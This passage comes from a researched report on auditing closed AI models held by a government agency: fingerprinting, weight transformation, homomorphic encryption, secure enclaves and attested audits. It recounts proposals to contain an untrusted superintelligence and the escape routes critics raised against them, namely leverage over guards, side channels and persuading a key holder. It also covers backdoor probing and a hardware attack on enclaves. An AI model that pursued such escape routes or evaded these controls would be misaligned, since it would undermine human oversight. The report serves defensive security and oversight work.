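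They proved that OML is possible if iO exists for the models in question and nobody can forge the tokens. So the scheme has a formal security argument, but it depends on a tool that nobody can use at this scale. They also proved that no version can withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. A further theorem gives a number of answers that is enough to copy the model. Let d measure the flexibility of the class of functions that the model belongs to. An attacker who collects

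N ≥ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

authorised answers to random prompts can find a function whose average squared error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a constant. Finding that function might take an impractical amount of computation, and d is huge for a large network.

In *OML*, a set of slides on the proposal, Cheng (2025) concludes that owners must limit how many queries they authorise. Such a limit is a problem for an auditor, who needs many queries for the same reason a thief does. The agency would have to ask the developer's permission for each test prompt, and the developer could refuse or stop answering. An isolated data centre would also need some channel to the developer, which defeats much of the purpose of isolating it.

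It is also unclear how the owner would enforce a rule such as Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance. The owner can count the agency's queries and charge for them, but can't tell what they are for unless h(x) reveals enough about the prompt. In that case, the agency is sending its secrets to the owner.

Without iO, a developer could use ordinary software obfuscation, which renames parts of the program, rearranges its structure and compiles it into a form that is harder to take apart. Cheng describes this as security by obscurity that only makes reverse engineering harder, and calls it dangerous for high-stakes models. Ordinary obfuscation has no formal security argument. An auditor would start with roughly black-box access and gain more if it managed to reverse-engineer the program.

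OML 1.0, the version the researchers built, detects unauthorised use after the fact instead of preventing it. Whoever hosts the model gets the full weights and promises to report and pay for each use. To catch cheats, the owner trains the model to give specific, unusual answers to certain secret questions. These question-and-answer pairs are called "fingerprints". If a service gives those answers, the owner can show that it is running the owner's model. Cheng reports that the team put 24,576 fingerprints into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with no measurable loss on standard tests, and that the fingerprints survived further fine-tuning.

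An agency with this model could use every white-box method. It could also modify the model freely, and if it used the model only internally, the owner could never ask it the secret questions. Cheng acknowledges that private use would escape detection and that the owner can't revoke access after granting it.

The fingerprints would also make auditing harder. Each one is technically a harmless backdoor, so an auditor who found a few strange question-and-answer pairs would have to work out whether they were fingerprints or signs of something worse. The developer couldn't resolve this by publishing the full list, because a dishonest host could then block those questions.

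### Transformed weights

A developer can also release transformed weights that give the same answers but don't reveal the originals. TaylorMLP, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the weights in some of a language model's layers with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a polynomial that approximates a function near a chosen point. It also slows the model, typically by up to eight times, so that the developer can sell the fast version.

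TaylorMLP came with no formal security argument. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines what such a scheme should guarantee. The weakest requirement is that no efficient attacker can recover the original weights from the released ones. A stronger one is that an attacker can't get the same answers with less computation than the released model needs. The paper also defines a test in which the attacker sees two original models trained on the same data and must guess which one a release came from. A scheme that fails the weakest requirement also fails this test, because an attacker who recovers the weights can compare them with the two originals.

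TaylorMLP failed the weakest requirement. Yang and colleagues attacked six models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters and recovered at least 99.7% of the transformed weights in each, to within 1% of their true values. The attack on the largest model took less than ten minutes of computing and cost 22 cents.

A scheme that met all three definitions still might not resist tampering. Yang and colleagues mention preventing modification as a goal, but none of their definitions requires it. The holder might be able to fine-tune the transformed weights without recovering the originals.

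TaylorMLP is broken, so an agency that received a model protected by it could spend 22 cents to recover almost all of the hidden weights, and then audit or modify them. If the scheme had been secure, it would still have let an auditor inspect more of the model than full obfuscation does. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, it transformed only about a fifth of the weights and left the rest readable. The transformed layers also output nearly the same values as the originals, so an auditor could have recorded activations between layers and used probes like those that caught the sleeper agents. But the agency could have altered those activations too, changing the model's behaviour without fine-tuning.

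## Homomorphic encryption: computing on weights nobody else can read

Obfuscation would let the agency run the model and read its answers without being able to read its weights, but nobody can obfuscate a language model. Homomorphic encryption also lets someone run a model without reading its weights, and researchers have already applied it to models with 8 billion weights. Its drawbacks for the agency are that it is slow and that the answers come out encrypted.

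### Adding and multiplying encrypted numbers

Suppose the developer picks 101 as a secret key. To encrypt a small number, the developer adds a random multiple of 101 to it. So 3 might become 3 + 47 × 101 = 4,750, and 4 might become 4 + 82 × 101 = 8,286. To decrypt, the developer divides by 101 and keeps the remainder.

Someone who doesn't know the key can still do arithmetic on the encrypted numbers:

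- 4,750 + 8,286 = 13,036, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 101
- 4,750 × 8,286 = 39,358,500, which leaves a remainder of 12

These are the right answers to 3 + 4 and 3 × 4, and the person doing the calculation never saw the numbers 3, 4, 7 or 12.

This toy scheme is easy to break, because anyone who learned that 4,750 stood for 3 would know that the key divides 4,747. Real schemes prevent this by mixing a small random error, or noise, into each encrypted number. In the toy, the developer could add noise by changing 3 to 23 and 4 to 14 before adding the multiples of 101, then keep only the last digit after decrypting. Addition still works, since 23 + 14 = 37 ends in 7. But multiplication makes the noise too large. The product, 23 × 14 = 322, is larger than the key, so decrypting leaves a remainder of 19, and the last digit is 9 when it should be 2.

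Real keys leave far more room, but each multiplication uses some of it up. In 2009, Craig Gentry published the first scheme that could carry out any computation, however long. Such schemes rely on bootstrapping, a computationally intensive step that refreshes an encrypted number so that the calculation can continue. Neural networks suit homomorphic encryption fairly well because they consist mostly of multiplications and additions. Programmers approximate the remaining operations with polynomials.

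### Who can read the answer

Now suppose one of the model's weights is 3. The developer gives the agency the encrypted version, 4,750, and the agency multiplies it by its own unencrypted input, 4. It gets 19,000, which is a valid encryption of 12. But the agency can't turn 19,000 into 12 without the key, and if it had the key, it could also turn 4,750 into 3.

What the encryption achieves therefore depends on what is encrypted and who has the key:

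| What is encrypted | Who holds the key | Who runs the model | Who can read the answer | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Agency | Developer or a cloud company | Agency | The prompt, from whoever runs the model |
| Weights | Developer | Agency | Developer | The weights, from the agency |
| Weights | Agency | Agency | Agency | Nothing |
| Prompt and weights | Developer | Cloud company | Developer | Both, from the cloud company |

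Intel's *HE-Transformer for nGraph*, the announcement of a research tool for encrypted neural networks, mentions that model owners could protect their models by deploying them encrypted. With this approach, shown in the second row of the table, the agency couldn't use the model alone. An obfuscated program would output the answer, 12, but an encrypted one would output an encrypted answer, such as 19,000, which the agency would have to send to the developer for decryption.

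In the Anthropic case, the developer could neither see the department's prompts nor shut the model down. A developer that held the decryption key could read the answers and stop decrypting them at any time. That would let it enforce a ban on mass surveillance, but few government agencies would accept the arrangement. The developer could also alter the answers, so even clean weights wouldn't protect the agency from sabotage.

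The agency could hide its answers by adding a secret number before sending them. It would send 19,000 + 50 = 19,050, the developer would decrypt this to 62, and the agency would subtract 50 to get 12. But the developer wouldn't know what it was decrypting, so the agency could instead send an encrypted weight plus 50, which is 4,800, get back 53, and learn that the weight is 3. To keep the weights secret, the developer must either see the answers or demand proof that each one came from the agreed calculation.

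### Two proposals for an encrypted AI

Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed homomorphic encryption for almost the opposite purpose, to protect the world from a model. (This is the same Paul Christiano who later worked on catching backdoor triggers as they arrive.) He imagined a superintelligent program, Hal, that nobody could trust, and an automatic test that could certify an AI as friendly to humans. The plan had four steps:

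1. Encrypt Hal's code and run it in encrypted form, well away from the key.
2. Let Hal write a proposed friendly AI to an encrypted output, then destroy Hal.
3. Run the friendliness test on the encrypted proposal, and decrypt a single bit that gives the verdict.
4. If the proposal passed, run the new AI in encrypted form and decrypt only its output.

The encryption's security supports the claim that running Hal is safe. If Hal could affect its surroundings in a way an efficient observer could detect, that observer could distinguish an encrypted run of Hal from an encrypted run of a harmless program, which would break the encryption.

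Most of the objections concerned the other parts of the plan. One reader thought it very unlikely that people could verify a finished mind from a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves. A reply agreed that the friendliness test was the weak point but defended the quarantine. Another reader worried that Hal might create people inside the encrypted computation and use their welfare as leverage over its guards. Christiano himself pointed out that a computer handling the key leaks some information about the key as radiation, which a capable enough AI might pick up. He also noted that if a problem has several correct solutions, Hal can influence the world by choosing among them.

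A later critic accepted the theory but argued that such encryption couldn't contain an AI in practice, because it would make computation between a thousand and a million times slower. The critic was considering encrypting an AI's whole development, including its training, which takes far more computation than running a finished model. The critic also warned that if the containment worked, it would give dangerous power to whoever held the keys. That concern also applies to the agency, on a smaller scale.

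*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) proposes replacing homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation, which splits a secret among several parties. To share the number 3 among three parties, someone picks a random line that has the value 3 at x = 0, such as 3 + 5x, and gives each party one of its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 13 and 18. A party can learn nothing about the 3 from its own value, but any two parties can work out the line by combining theirs. The parties can add and multiply shared secrets by calculating with their own values and exchanging messages. In a demonstration on Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, this was only about three times slower than running the program normally.

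The demonstration assumed that everyone follows the rules. Any two of the three parties could recover the developer's weights by combining their values, so if the agency were one of them, it would need only one accomplice. The parties also have to keep exchanging messages during the calculation, which is awkward for a data centre that is meant to be isolated.

A 2017 tutorial by Andrew Trask (iamtrask) came closer to the agency's problem. It shows, with what he called "toy-ish" code, how to train a small neural network with encrypted weights on unencrypted data. This would let the owner train a valuable network on insecure machines without someone stealing it. The network could make only encrypted predictions, and a person with the key could decrypt single predictions or the whole network. Trask presented this as a possible technical answer to fears that a powerful AI might harm humanity.

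Some readers replied that a superintelligence could persuade the person with the key to release it. Others said that the main danger was an AI pursuing the wrong goal, and that being unable to read its outputs wouldn't help with that. One defender answered that the encryption was instead useful for keeping bad actors from altering the AI.

Homomorphic encryption alone makes a model's weights unreadable but doesn't prevent tampering. Anyone can add 1 to the encrypted weight 4,750, and the result, 4,751, decrypts to 4. Fine-tuning is also arithmetic, and Trask's network learns while its weights are encrypted. An agency with encrypted weights could therefore fine-tune them towards a forbidden behaviour, although it couldn't see how well the training was going. The developer's only protection is to refuse to decrypt answers from altered weights, which requires being able to recognise them.

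### Current costs

Four papers from 2026 give costs for Llama-3-8B:

- Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, generate text token by token and reuse encrypted intermediate results from earlier tokens.
- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MOAI*, process thousands of prompts together to spread the cost.
- Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, publish a complete system that others can run.
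- You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, divide the work automatically among several graphics chips.

| System | Hardware | Input | Reported time | Time per token | Weights encrypted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | One A100 | 64-token prompt, 512 tokens in total | 1.61 minutes per new token | 97 s | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | One graphics chip | 8 tokens | 224.5 s, averaged over a batch | 28 s | No |
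| Zhang and colleagues | One graphics chip | 1 token | 26.9 s, averaged over a batch | 27 s | No |
| Fan and colleagues | One H100 | 128 tokens | 366.4 s | 2.9 s | No |
| You and colleagues | One H100 | 128 tokens | 94.5 s | 0.7 s | No |
| You and colleagues | Eight H100s | 128 tokens | 25.3 s | 0.2 s | No |

All four systems are designed for a customer who sends an encrypted prompt to a server that holds the weights unencrypted. Fan and colleagues even treat the weights as public.

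The times per token aren't directly comparable. The last three rows measure how long the model takes to read a prompt, whose tokens it can process together. Only the first row measures how long it takes to write an answer, which it has to do one token at a time. At that speed, a 300-token reply would take about eight hours. Yu and colleagues obtained the first row's time by adding up the times of separate steps, and bootstrapping accounts for more than half of it.

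An ordinary copy of the model takes up about 16 gigabytes. An A100 can read that much from memory in about 8 milliseconds, which is roughly the least time it needs to produce one token without encryption. The encrypted version is therefore about 12,000 times slower, well within the critic's range.

The averages from Zhang and colleagues also understate the wait for a result. Their method packs 32,768 numbers into each encrypted object, enough for 4,096 prompts of eight tokens. If the average of 224.5 seconds per prompt covers a full batch, as it does in their tests on BERT, an older model, the whole batch takes 4,096 × 224.5 seconds, or more than ten days. A customer with a single prompt would wait just as long, because each operation takes the same time however many prompts are in the batch.

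Encrypted computation is quickly getting faster. A 2025 system called THOR needed about ten minutes to run BERT on one A100. THOR's method took 24.6 seconds on the same kind of chip when You et al. ran it. The approximations don't seem to hurt the model much. Yu et al. found almost no change in Llama's test scores when they replaced its more complicated operations with polynomials. Fan et al. found a slight loss from doing this without encryption, but their paper leaves the result for the encrypted model blank.

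The agency would need more computation because its model's weights would be encrypted. It could leave its prompts unencrypted, but this would help only at the start. Once the model multiplies a prompt by encrypted weights, the result is encrypted, and every later layer has to multiply two encrypted quantities.

The table of operations in *MOAI* gives a rough idea of how much slower multiplication would be with encrypted weights than with readable ones. One step multiplies encrypted activations by readable weights, performing about 134 million multiplications (8 × 4,096 × 4,096) in 20.2 seconds. Another multiplies two encrypted matrices for each of 32 attention heads, performing about 262,000 multiplications (32 × 8 × 128 × 8) in 8.6 seconds. Each multiplication in the second step takes about 200 times as long. Operations involving readable weights account for about 179 of the 224.5 seconds.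 If all of them became 200 times slower, an eight-token prompt would take about ten hours on average, even in a full batch.

This estimate is crude. Part of the difference comes from rearranging the encrypted data in the second step, and a system built for encrypted weights would organise the work differently. But it would need a lot of memory. Yu and colleagues report that Llama's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes once converted into the form their calculation needs, even before encryption. Encrypting them would roughly double that, because encryption replaces each polynomial with two.

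### Auditing encrypted weights

An auditor could in principle run almost any white-box test on encrypted weights. The sleeper-agent probe, for example, computes d · h(x), which takes only multiplication and addition once the auditor has the activations. The auditor could compute the activations, the direction d and the score without reading any of them. As in Christiano's plan, the key holder could then decrypt only a one-bit verdict, such as whether the score exceeded a threshold. The agency would get the result of a test that normally needs full access to the weights, while the developer would reveal very little about them.

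But if the developer holds the key, it decrypts the evidence about its own model and could report a low score whatever the true one was. The agency could guard against this by mixing in numbers it had encrypted itself and checking that the developer decrypted them correctly. Real schemes let anyone encrypt numbers with a public key. The check works only if the developer can't tell these numbers from the real scores, so the agency would have to disguise both. Even an honest developer has good reason to refuse disguised requests, since the agency could use them to extract the weights.

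Encryption also hides which model is in the file. If the agency runs its tests and its daily work on the same encrypted file, it knows that both use the same weights, but it can't easily tell whether an outside evaluator approved those weights. The developer adds fresh randomness each time it encrypts (in the toy scheme, 3 could also have become 1,215), so two encrypted copies of one model have different hashes.

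The agency knows even less if someone else runs the model. A cloud company could save money by running a smaller model on the encrypted prompt, and the answer would still decrypt normally. Yu and colleagues assume that both sides follow the protocol, and Fan and colleagues explicitly exclude servers that don't. Without that assumption, the customer would need a separate proof that the server ran the right computation on the right weights.

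Time limits the audit too. At the speed that You and colleagues report for one H100, running a probe on 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens would take about 26 hours, which is feasible. Test conversations would take much longer. Treutlein and colleagues used about 2,100 per model to catch their saboteurs, and generating one reply in each, at eight hours per reply, would take a single A100 almost two years. Both figures assume readable weights, so a sealed model would take longer.

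Exploratory work would be harder still. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for usually examines some activations, forms a guess and then examines others. With encrypted weights, the key holder would have to decrypt the activations at each step, and each decryption would reveal a little more about the model.

The developer and the agency could give the key to an outside body that both trust to decrypt answers and test results honestly. The agency would no longer depend on the developer's word. But anyone with the key and the encrypted file can recover the weights, so the developer would have to trust that body not to obtain a copy of the file.

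## Enclaves that lock a model on the recipient's own machines

A secure enclave is an area of a machine that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor decrypts the weights and runs the model inside it. The agency sends in a prompt and gets back a readable answer at close to normal speed, whereas homomorphic encryption is slow and returns encrypted answers. However, the developer has to trust a chip in the agency's building.

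### From a key in the chip to a running model

The manufacturer first builds a secret signing key into each processor and issues a certificate for that key, so anyone who receives a signed statement can check that it came from a genuine chip. The later steps all depend on the key staying secret.

When the agency starts an enclave, the processor encrypts whatever the enclave stores in the computer's memory. The processor uses a temporary key for this and relies on isolation to protect data inside the processor itself, according to Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*. The operating system, which can normally read everything on a machine, can access only encrypted data. The processor also disables debugging tools, which would otherwise let the agency pause the program and look at the weights.

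The developer then needs to know which software is in the enclave. The hardware measures the first layer of software, and each layer measures the next one before starting it, from the startup code to the program that loads the model. A measurement is a hash. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the layers and H is the hash function, the running total after layer i is

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(sᵢ))

where ‖ joins two values end to end and m₀ is a fixed starting value. Changing one bit of any layer changes every total from that point on. A malicious layer can't cover its tracks, because its hash was in the total before it started running, and nobody can feasibly work out what to add to the total to bring it back to the approved value.

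The chip signs the final total to produce an attestation, a statement of which software the enclave is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by an AI security company and the maker of Claude, describes how the enclave uses the attestation to obtain the model. The encrypted weights can be stored on any disk, while a server holds the key.

1. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
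2. It sends the server an attestation that includes the measurements and the public key.
3. The server checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the software the developer has approved.
4. If they match, the server encrypts the model's key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. Only the enclave can decrypt it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and loads the model.

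If the agency alters the loading program to copy the weights to a disk, the measurements no longer match and the server withholds the key.

This also makes the model harder to modify. With homomorphic encryption, anyone could add 1 to an encrypted weight, whereas an enclave can use a standard method such as AES-GCM, which detects changes to the encrypted file. The agency can't alter the model's activations either, and it can fine-tune the model only if the approved program includes that function. The developer can also put its filters for harmful requests inside the enclave, where the agency can't switch them off. The agency can still write any prompt and train another model on the answers.

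It is hard to find a suitable place for the key server when the data centre is isolated. A server at the developer's office would need a connection to the data centre, and if the agency ran an ordinary key server itself, it could take the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider running the key server inside an enclave, which would solve both problems. However, some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the server might have to keep the key in encrypted memory and never switch off.

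### Bringing GPUs inside the boundary

Large language models run mainly on GPUs, which are separate chips, so the weights have to leave the main processor. One option is to reserve an ordinary GPU for the enclave and block everything else from using it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure, because the weights travel to the GPU unencrypted.

Recent NVIDIA GPUs can instead form an enclave of their own. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, disables its debugging features and supplies its own signed report. It then exchanges only encrypted data with the enclave on the main processor. The links between GPUs in the same server can also be encrypted, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

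*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) explains that the hardware blocks outsiders from reading the GPU's own memory but doesn't encrypt it. The GPU therefore works on unencrypted data, and on a B300, a chip from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed. The delays come from moving data between the CPU and the GPU. Transfer speed to the GPU fell from 55 gigabytes per second to 11, and even a tiny transfer had a fixed setup delay.

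How much this slows a language model depends on how often its software moves data:

| Source | Task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, large model, tuned | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, large model, tuned | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 10–13% |
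| Yin and Wang | Answering prompts on B300s | 13–27% |

On a single B200, most of the improvement came from letting the processor send the GPU a long series of commands at once instead of one at a time. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of their loss on one kind of model by changing a single setting. Loading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a different way took 8.4 seconds instead of 287.

Both teams work for companies in the confidential computing business, and neither tested whether the protection holds. But there is little doubt about the speed. If an unprotected model takes 8 milliseconds to produce a token, even a 27% loss of speed raises that to only about 11 milliseconds, whereas the homomorphic version of Llama-3-8B took 97 seconds.

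When a model runs on several B300s, whoever operates the server runs the software that controls the switch between the GPUs. Yin and Wang found that the attestation doesn't yet cover that software or how it routes data. The agency operates the server in its own data centre, so the developer would have to trust the agency on both.

### Leasing a model to an untrusted customer

Companies often use enclaves to protect the customer from the developer. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, offers a service in which even Cohere can't see what customers send to its models. The agency already has that protection because the model runs in its own building, but the model's developer wants protection from the agency.

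The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, and Mithril Security, a startup, built an early demonstration of a model locked in an enclave. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a "custodian" that leases a model to a "borrower" it doesn't trust with the weights. The borrower runs the model on its own machines in an Intel enclave. The custodian receives reliable reports of how much computing the borrower does, and has an off-switch that the borrower can't remove. The institute suggested that a country such as the United States could lease advanced models to its allies this way. It also said the demonstration wasn't ready for use, because it ran on ordinary processors instead of GPUs and some known attacks on the hardware still needed countermeasures.

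An off-switch, like a decryption key held by the developer, would let the developer enforce its contract but also cut the agency off at will.

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a more detailed scheme called the Weight Custody Manifest. The manifest is a file that travels with the model, identifies the weights, and lists the software and hardware that may unlock them. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key server both sign it. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the exchange, which adds a safeguard to the steps above. The server first sends a random challenge that it will accept only once, and the enclave has to include it in the attestation. This prevents the agency from reusing a good attestation after changing the software.

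Imran Siddique of OPAQUE writes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the enclave must also renew its permission at agreed intervals, and must stop answering and erase its key if it fails to. The enclave therefore needs a clock it can trust, since the agency could otherwise set the time back. An isolated agency would also need a way to renew, perhaps by having someone carry the messages in and out. Short intervals give the developer more control, but a missed delivery could leave the agency without its model.

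Expiry also helps when the developer finds a security flaw in the loading program. The developer has to publish a new version and stop releasing keys to the old one. Otherwise the agency could keep the old version and use the flaw to get at the weights.

The Manifest's public demonstration runs the key server and a simulated enclave in one ordinary program, with made-up attestations and a placeholder instead of a real key. In Siddique's example, the server releases the placeholder to the approved software but not to an altered version. A set of 91 tests also passes, but the tests use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. The public can therefore confirm that the rules work as written, but not that any chip enforces them.

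OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. That is better evidence, though Microsoft and Google had no reason to attack those servers, whereas a customer who wants the weights might have one.

### Gemini in customers' own buildings

Google already sells something close to what the agency wants. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced that customers would be able to run Google's closed Gemini models on NVIDIA Blackwell machines in their own data centres. The isolated version of the platform was authorised for US government work at the Secret and Top Secret levels. Early customers included several Singapore government agencies, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin,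 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash and servers with B300 chips were generally available on the isolated platform by October 2026.

Buck's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*, NVIDIA's account of the arrangement, emphasises that the enclave protects customers' prompts and fine-tuning data. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* adds that the enclave lets model owners protect their models from tampering.

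*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* reports that nobody, including the customer, can extract or inspect the weights of the single-server version. If the machine detects tampering, it switches off, loses the model and records the violation. The customer then has to return it to the supplier, Dell or Google. To get a new version of Gemini, the machine has to connect briefly through a private channel.

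An agency could therefore buy a sealed model from a leading developer today. But a false alarm could put the machine out of service, and the agency couldn't examine the weights for a backdoor. The agencies that Mitchell describes, which run NVIDIA's open models on isolated machines, have neither problem.

### When the attacker owns the machine

The developer has to protect the model from a recipient who owns the building, the server and the operating system, and who can open the case, whereas most computer security assumes a remote attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include physical attacks in their list of risks from the underlying hardware. They also cite a report by the research organisation RAND on securing the weights of dangerous models. For its two highest levels of security, RAND requires enclaves with protection against physical attack.

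In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company showed that current enclaves offer little protection against an attacker who has physical access to the server and controls its operating system. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues obtained attestation keys from a fully updated Intel machine. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They say a hobbyist could carry out the attack.

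The attack affected both of Intel's enclave systems, SGX and TDX, and AMD's SEV-SNP, including the version in AMD's Zen 5 server processors. NVIDIA's system relies on an enclave on the main processor, so the researchers could pass NVIDIA's checks while running programs with no protection, without breaking the GPUs directly. They also defeated dstack, the software that Yin and Wang used to launch their enclaves.

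With a stolen attestation key, the agency could sign a false statement that an approved program was running in an enclave. The developer's server would receive a genuine signature and the right measurements, and would send the key to the weights. Pogorelec notes that the Weight Custody Manifest has this limit too, because a valid signature looks the same whether the chip or a thief produced it. Once the agency had a readable copy, it could modify it like any open model, and an expired permission or off-switch would not affect that copy.

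Intel and AMD published advisories but said their products don't promise to resist attacks that require physical access, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. The security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against. The chip makers' position makes some sense for a large cloud company, which guards its own buildings and has a reputation to lose, but it doesn't help a developer whose customer owns the machine.

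The flaw will be hard to fix. Intel's older enclaves encrypted memory more strongly but protected at most 512 megabytes. Intel switched to weaker encryption to protect up to a terabyte on servers, and it has indicated that a software update can't change the encryption built into current processors. Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

New AI chips don't necessarily solve this, because they still depend on a main processor. *What's new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November* (2026) presents Google's TPU 8tx as offering confidential computing for regulated industries. The chip comes with AMD's fifth-generation EPYC processors, the Zen 5 processors from which Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys.

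Users of enclaves have mostly responded by checking where the hardware is. Some now accept attestations only from machines in a trusted cloud, or only from particular processors they know are in a secure place. Neither check suits a server that must be in the agency's own building, unless someone the developer trusts guards it there. A case that detects intrusion might help more. Google's single-server product seems to have one, and makers of specialised devices for storing cryptographic keys have long used such protection. But the claim that customers can't get at Gemini's weights even when they have the machine goes beyond what Intel and AMD promise for their processors, so it depends heavily on how well the rest of the machine resists attack.

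Enclaves are still useful to the developer. They make it much harder for a hacker on the network to steal the weights, and a thief who takes only the disks gets an encrypted file. They also prevent casual tampering by the agency's staff. Getting around an enclave takes a deliberate act that would be hard to explain as an accident, which makes a contract easier to enforce. But an enclave on current hardware offers little resistance to an agency that is determined to modify the model and willing to break the contract.

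### What the agency learns from an attestation

The agency can also use the attestation to check what the developer's program does with its prompts and whether the model is the one it agreed to buy. A stolen signing key is less of a worry for the agency than for the developer, because the agency controls access to the machine.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting everyone involved read the loading program's source code. The code contains no secrets, since the weights arrive separately. The agency can check that the code doesn't save prompts or send them anywhere, then compile it and compare the result with the developer's version. If the build process always produces identical files, the two should match bit for bit, and the attestation then shows that the enclave is running this same program.

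The loading program's measurement doesn't identify the model, because the program is generic and its measurement is the same whichever weights it loads. To tie the weights to the attestation, the Weight Custody Manifest names them, and a loading program could also hash the weights after decrypting them and include the hash in a signed report. If an outside evaluator had tested a model with the same hash, the agency would know it was running the version the evaluator tested, even if the two encrypted copies differed.

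*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of guarantee as proof that an output came from running a particular program on a particular input. The proof doesn't show whether the program is any good. Siddique likewise notes that if the approved loading program has a function for exporting the weights, the attested version has it too. The guarantee also doesn't show that the weights are safe, since an enclave will run a backdoored model with its backdoor intact.

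The enclave also limits what the agency can do to find out. The agency can send as many prompts as the developer's program allows, but with debugging disabled it can't record activations or compute gradients. To use those methods, it would need an approved program that runs them inside the enclave and releases only the results.

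## Auditing a model inside an enclave

A program like that would undercut step 4 of the argument for a conflict, because the agency could test the weights without receiving them. The two sides would have to agree on the program first, because a badly written one could leak the weights to the agency or the agency's tests to the developer. Several teams have tried this on real hardware.

### A rehearsal with public stand-ins

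OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, ran an early trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). None of the material was secret. GPT-2, a small model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

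Each organisation first provided a mock version of what it wanted to protect, in the same format but with invented contents. A researcher used the mock versions to write a test program, then submitted it with rules for how the enclave could use the real versions. The enclave, an NVIDIA H100 with an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud, loaded the model and the five rows only after both organisations had read and approved the program. It then ran the test, sent the researcher the results and shut down.

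Even with everyone on the same call, this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the test. The test used only five rows of public data, whereas a real safety evaluation would have a longer program and higher stakes. The researcher could also see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a developer would usually want to hide. Trask and colleagues warn that in larger systems, the timing of messages between GPUs could also reveal details of the model.

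### Letting later users check the audit

The 2024 trial served the two organisations that took part. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that also serves someone who wasn't there, namely the user who relies on the model afterwards. They set six security goals:

- The signed report identifies the exact weights and code of the model.
- It also identifies the exact version of the audit.
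- The weights and the test data stay confidential.
- Anyone can look up the hashes of the model, the audit and the enclave's software, and rebuild that software.
- The enclave keeps nothing from one session to the next, so no user's prompts linger.
- Users can verify that an answer came from the audited model.

During the audit, the developer encrypts the model for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the test program and data. The enclave runs the program on the model and publishes a signed statement in a public log. The statement links the hashes of the model, program and data to a single result, R.

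When someone later wants to use the model, a fresh enclave fetches this statement. It hashes the weights it is about to load and stops if they don't match the ones in the statement. Every answer then arrives with a signature over

HASH(M) ‖ p ‖ x ‖ R

where M is the model, p the prompt and x the answer. A user who gets a harmful answer can show a regulator that a model with a passing result produced it.

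The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's enclaves, which have no GPU and little memory. The researchers therefore compressed the model, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests and compared it with the same compressed model on an unprotected processor and the uncompressed model on a GPU:

| | Enclave | Processor without an enclave | GPU without an enclave |
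|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

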